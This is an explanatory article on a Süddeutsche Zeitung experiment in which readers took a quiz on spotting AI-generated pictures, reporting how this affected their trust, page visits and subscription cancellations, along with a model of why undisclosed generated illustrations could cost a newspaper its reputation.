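Few readers can tell AI-modified pictures from real photographs. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, visitors to the Süddeutsche Zeitung website and subscribers on its mailing list took a quiz with three pairs of pictures. Each pair contained a real photograph and an AI-modified version of another photograph. Readers had to say whether AI had generated the left picture, the right one, both or neither. They answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random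 guessing.

About 2 per cent of readers got all three pairs right and 36 per cent got none, compared with about 2 and 42 per cent expected from guessing. The answer choices made the quiz harder, since a reader who knew that each pair contained one generated picture could have averaged 50 per cent by guessing. The table compares the result with those of the other recent tests.

| Test | Task | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
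|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz | Choose left, right, both or neither | 28% | 25% |
| Online quiz with 165 players | Sort single images into real and generated | 54% | 50% |
| Protest experiment, without credit or label | Say whether one news picture is AI-generated | 49% | 50% |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* | Judge everyday scenes or special scenarios | About 69% and 60% | 50% |

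(The protest and *Bridging the Gap* figures average the scores for real and generated pictures.)

All these tests used generators from 2025 or earlier, so readers would probably find the newest pictures at least as hard.

### What doubt did for a German newspaper

The quiz was part of *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, an experiment that Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and Sen ran with the Süddeutsche. They wanted to know whether readers who realised how hard fakes are to spot would turn to a newspaper they trusted. Campante reasoned that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*.

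Of the 17,199 participants, 94 per cent were subscribers. The researchers randomly gave about half of the participants the AI quiz. The others had the much easier task of identifying which countries real photographs came from, and scored 88 per cent. For about 6,000 participants, the researchers could also track visits to the newspaper's pages and later cancellations.

| Measure | Effect of the AI quiz |
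|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in a typical outlet or platform | Down about 0.05 standard deviations |
| Combined index of trust in all six | Down about 0.1 standard deviations |
| Daily visits over the next three days | Up 2.5% |
| Still subscribing after five months | Up 1.2 percentage points |

Trust in the Süddeutsche fell by only about 0.02 points, from 2.91 on a scale with a maximum of 3, while trust in the tabloid Bild and in Instagram fell by about 0.05 points each. The Süddeutsche's lead over both therefore grew slightly. Its trust score may have fallen less partly because nearly everyone gave the paper the top score, which left little room for their answers to differ.

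Readers in the experiment averaged 4.7 visits a day, so a 2.5 per cent rise means one extra visit per reader about every nine days. Given the margin of error, the rise could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 5 per cent. The average rise over two weeks was smaller, at about 1.5 per cent. Only heavy readers visited more.

The effect on subscriptions was larger in practical terms. After five months, about 41 of every 1,000 readers who took the geography quiz had cancelled, compared with 29 of every 1,000 who took the AI quiz. The researchers estimate that a drop in cancellations of this size would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

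To check whether a difficult quiz is simply more engaging than an easy one, the researchers compared people who thought the geography quiz was hard with those who thought it was easy, and found no difference. They also found that the extra visits didn't come through social media and that readers didn't seek out more articles about AI. It is less clear why the subscription effect lasted. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 showed no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

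Campante and colleagues (2025) registered a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. One group received an email with an article and quiz on recognising deepfake videos, another received an email with an ordinary article, and a third received no email. The trial finished in October 2025 and may provide more evidence, but its registry entry lists no results.

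### Could undisclosed illustrations forfeit the reward?

The researchers explain their result with a model in which readers prefer outlets whose reports stay close to the truth. They call the spread of an outlet's reports around the truth its variance, which can be thought of as noise. Fakes would add the same noise to every outlet, but a careful one lets through only a fraction of it, α:

noise afterwards = noise before + α × noise from unchecked fakes

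Suppose a careful newspaper has a noise level of 1 and its careless rival has 2, and that unchecked fakes would add 4 to each. (These numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Careful newspaper | Careless rival | How much noisier the rival is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 2 | 2 times |
| The careful newspaper stops three-quarters of them | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| The careful newspaper stops none | 5 | 6 | 1.2 times |

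In the second row, the careful newspaper deserves less trust than before, but readers have more reason to choose it over its rival. In the third row, it has lost nearly all its advantage over the rival.

An undisclosed illustration moves a newspaper towards the third row only if it misleads readers about the news, as a realistic picture of a flood that never happened would. Deliberately presenting such a picture as evidence is therefore the clearest way to lose the reward. Publishing one by accident affects the noise level in the same way, but readers may forgive a newspaper that corrects the mistake promptly.

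Readers can't measure noise directly, so a newspaper might keep the reward as long as nobody notices its generated pictures, but it would have a lot to lose if somebody did. The Süddeutsche advertises itself with the line "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." An unlabelled generated photograph would contradict that promise even if the article beside it were accurate. No experiment has tested whether subscribers would cancel over one, but the possible saving is small compared with the €456,000 that the researchers estimated. If each generated picture saved the paper €20, it would need about 23,000 of them a year to match that amount.

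In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on checking. They generally spend more as misinformation rises, and the best outlets spend the most. Real newsrooms don't always follow this pattern. Abu-Fadel notes that the BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit, even though investigators say the work is getting harder. The extra revenue may arrive too slowly to pay for a verification desk, or managers may not connect that revenue with verification.

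Many outlets may also be unable to gain the reward. Most people in the experiment already paid for the Süddeutsche and trusted it almost completely. A little-known local newspaper can't assume that worried readers will choose it over a larger competitor.

### Does familiarity make readers usefully cautious?

Some people might welcome more generated pictures in the news, labelled or not, because readers who see them often will learn not to believe everything they see. On this view, the discovery of an undisclosed illustration would help teach readers the caution they need before they see a hostile fake.

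Teaching readers to doubt news pictures is useful only if they doubt the right ones. If a reader sees 1,000 news pictures, 20 of them fake, and general caution leads them to reject one in ten at random, they will on average reject two fakes and 98 genuine photographs. This ratio gets worse as fakes become rarer, and *Echoes of Doubt* cites research suggesting that people come across misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed.

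Caution about sources works better. Süddeutsche readers who learned how easily pictures can deceive them spent more time with a newspaper that checks its pictures. Ahmed advises voters to be sceptical of any photograph or clip about voting with no clear source, and to get voting information from their local election office. Readers can follow this advice even if they cannot recognise a generated picture, and it also protects them against old photographs with false captions.

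Practising on examples can also help readers judge pictures themselves, but they need to know which examples were AI-generated. A newspaper's labelled illustrations could help with this. A reader who mistakes an unlabelled one for a photograph gets a false idea of what photographs look like.
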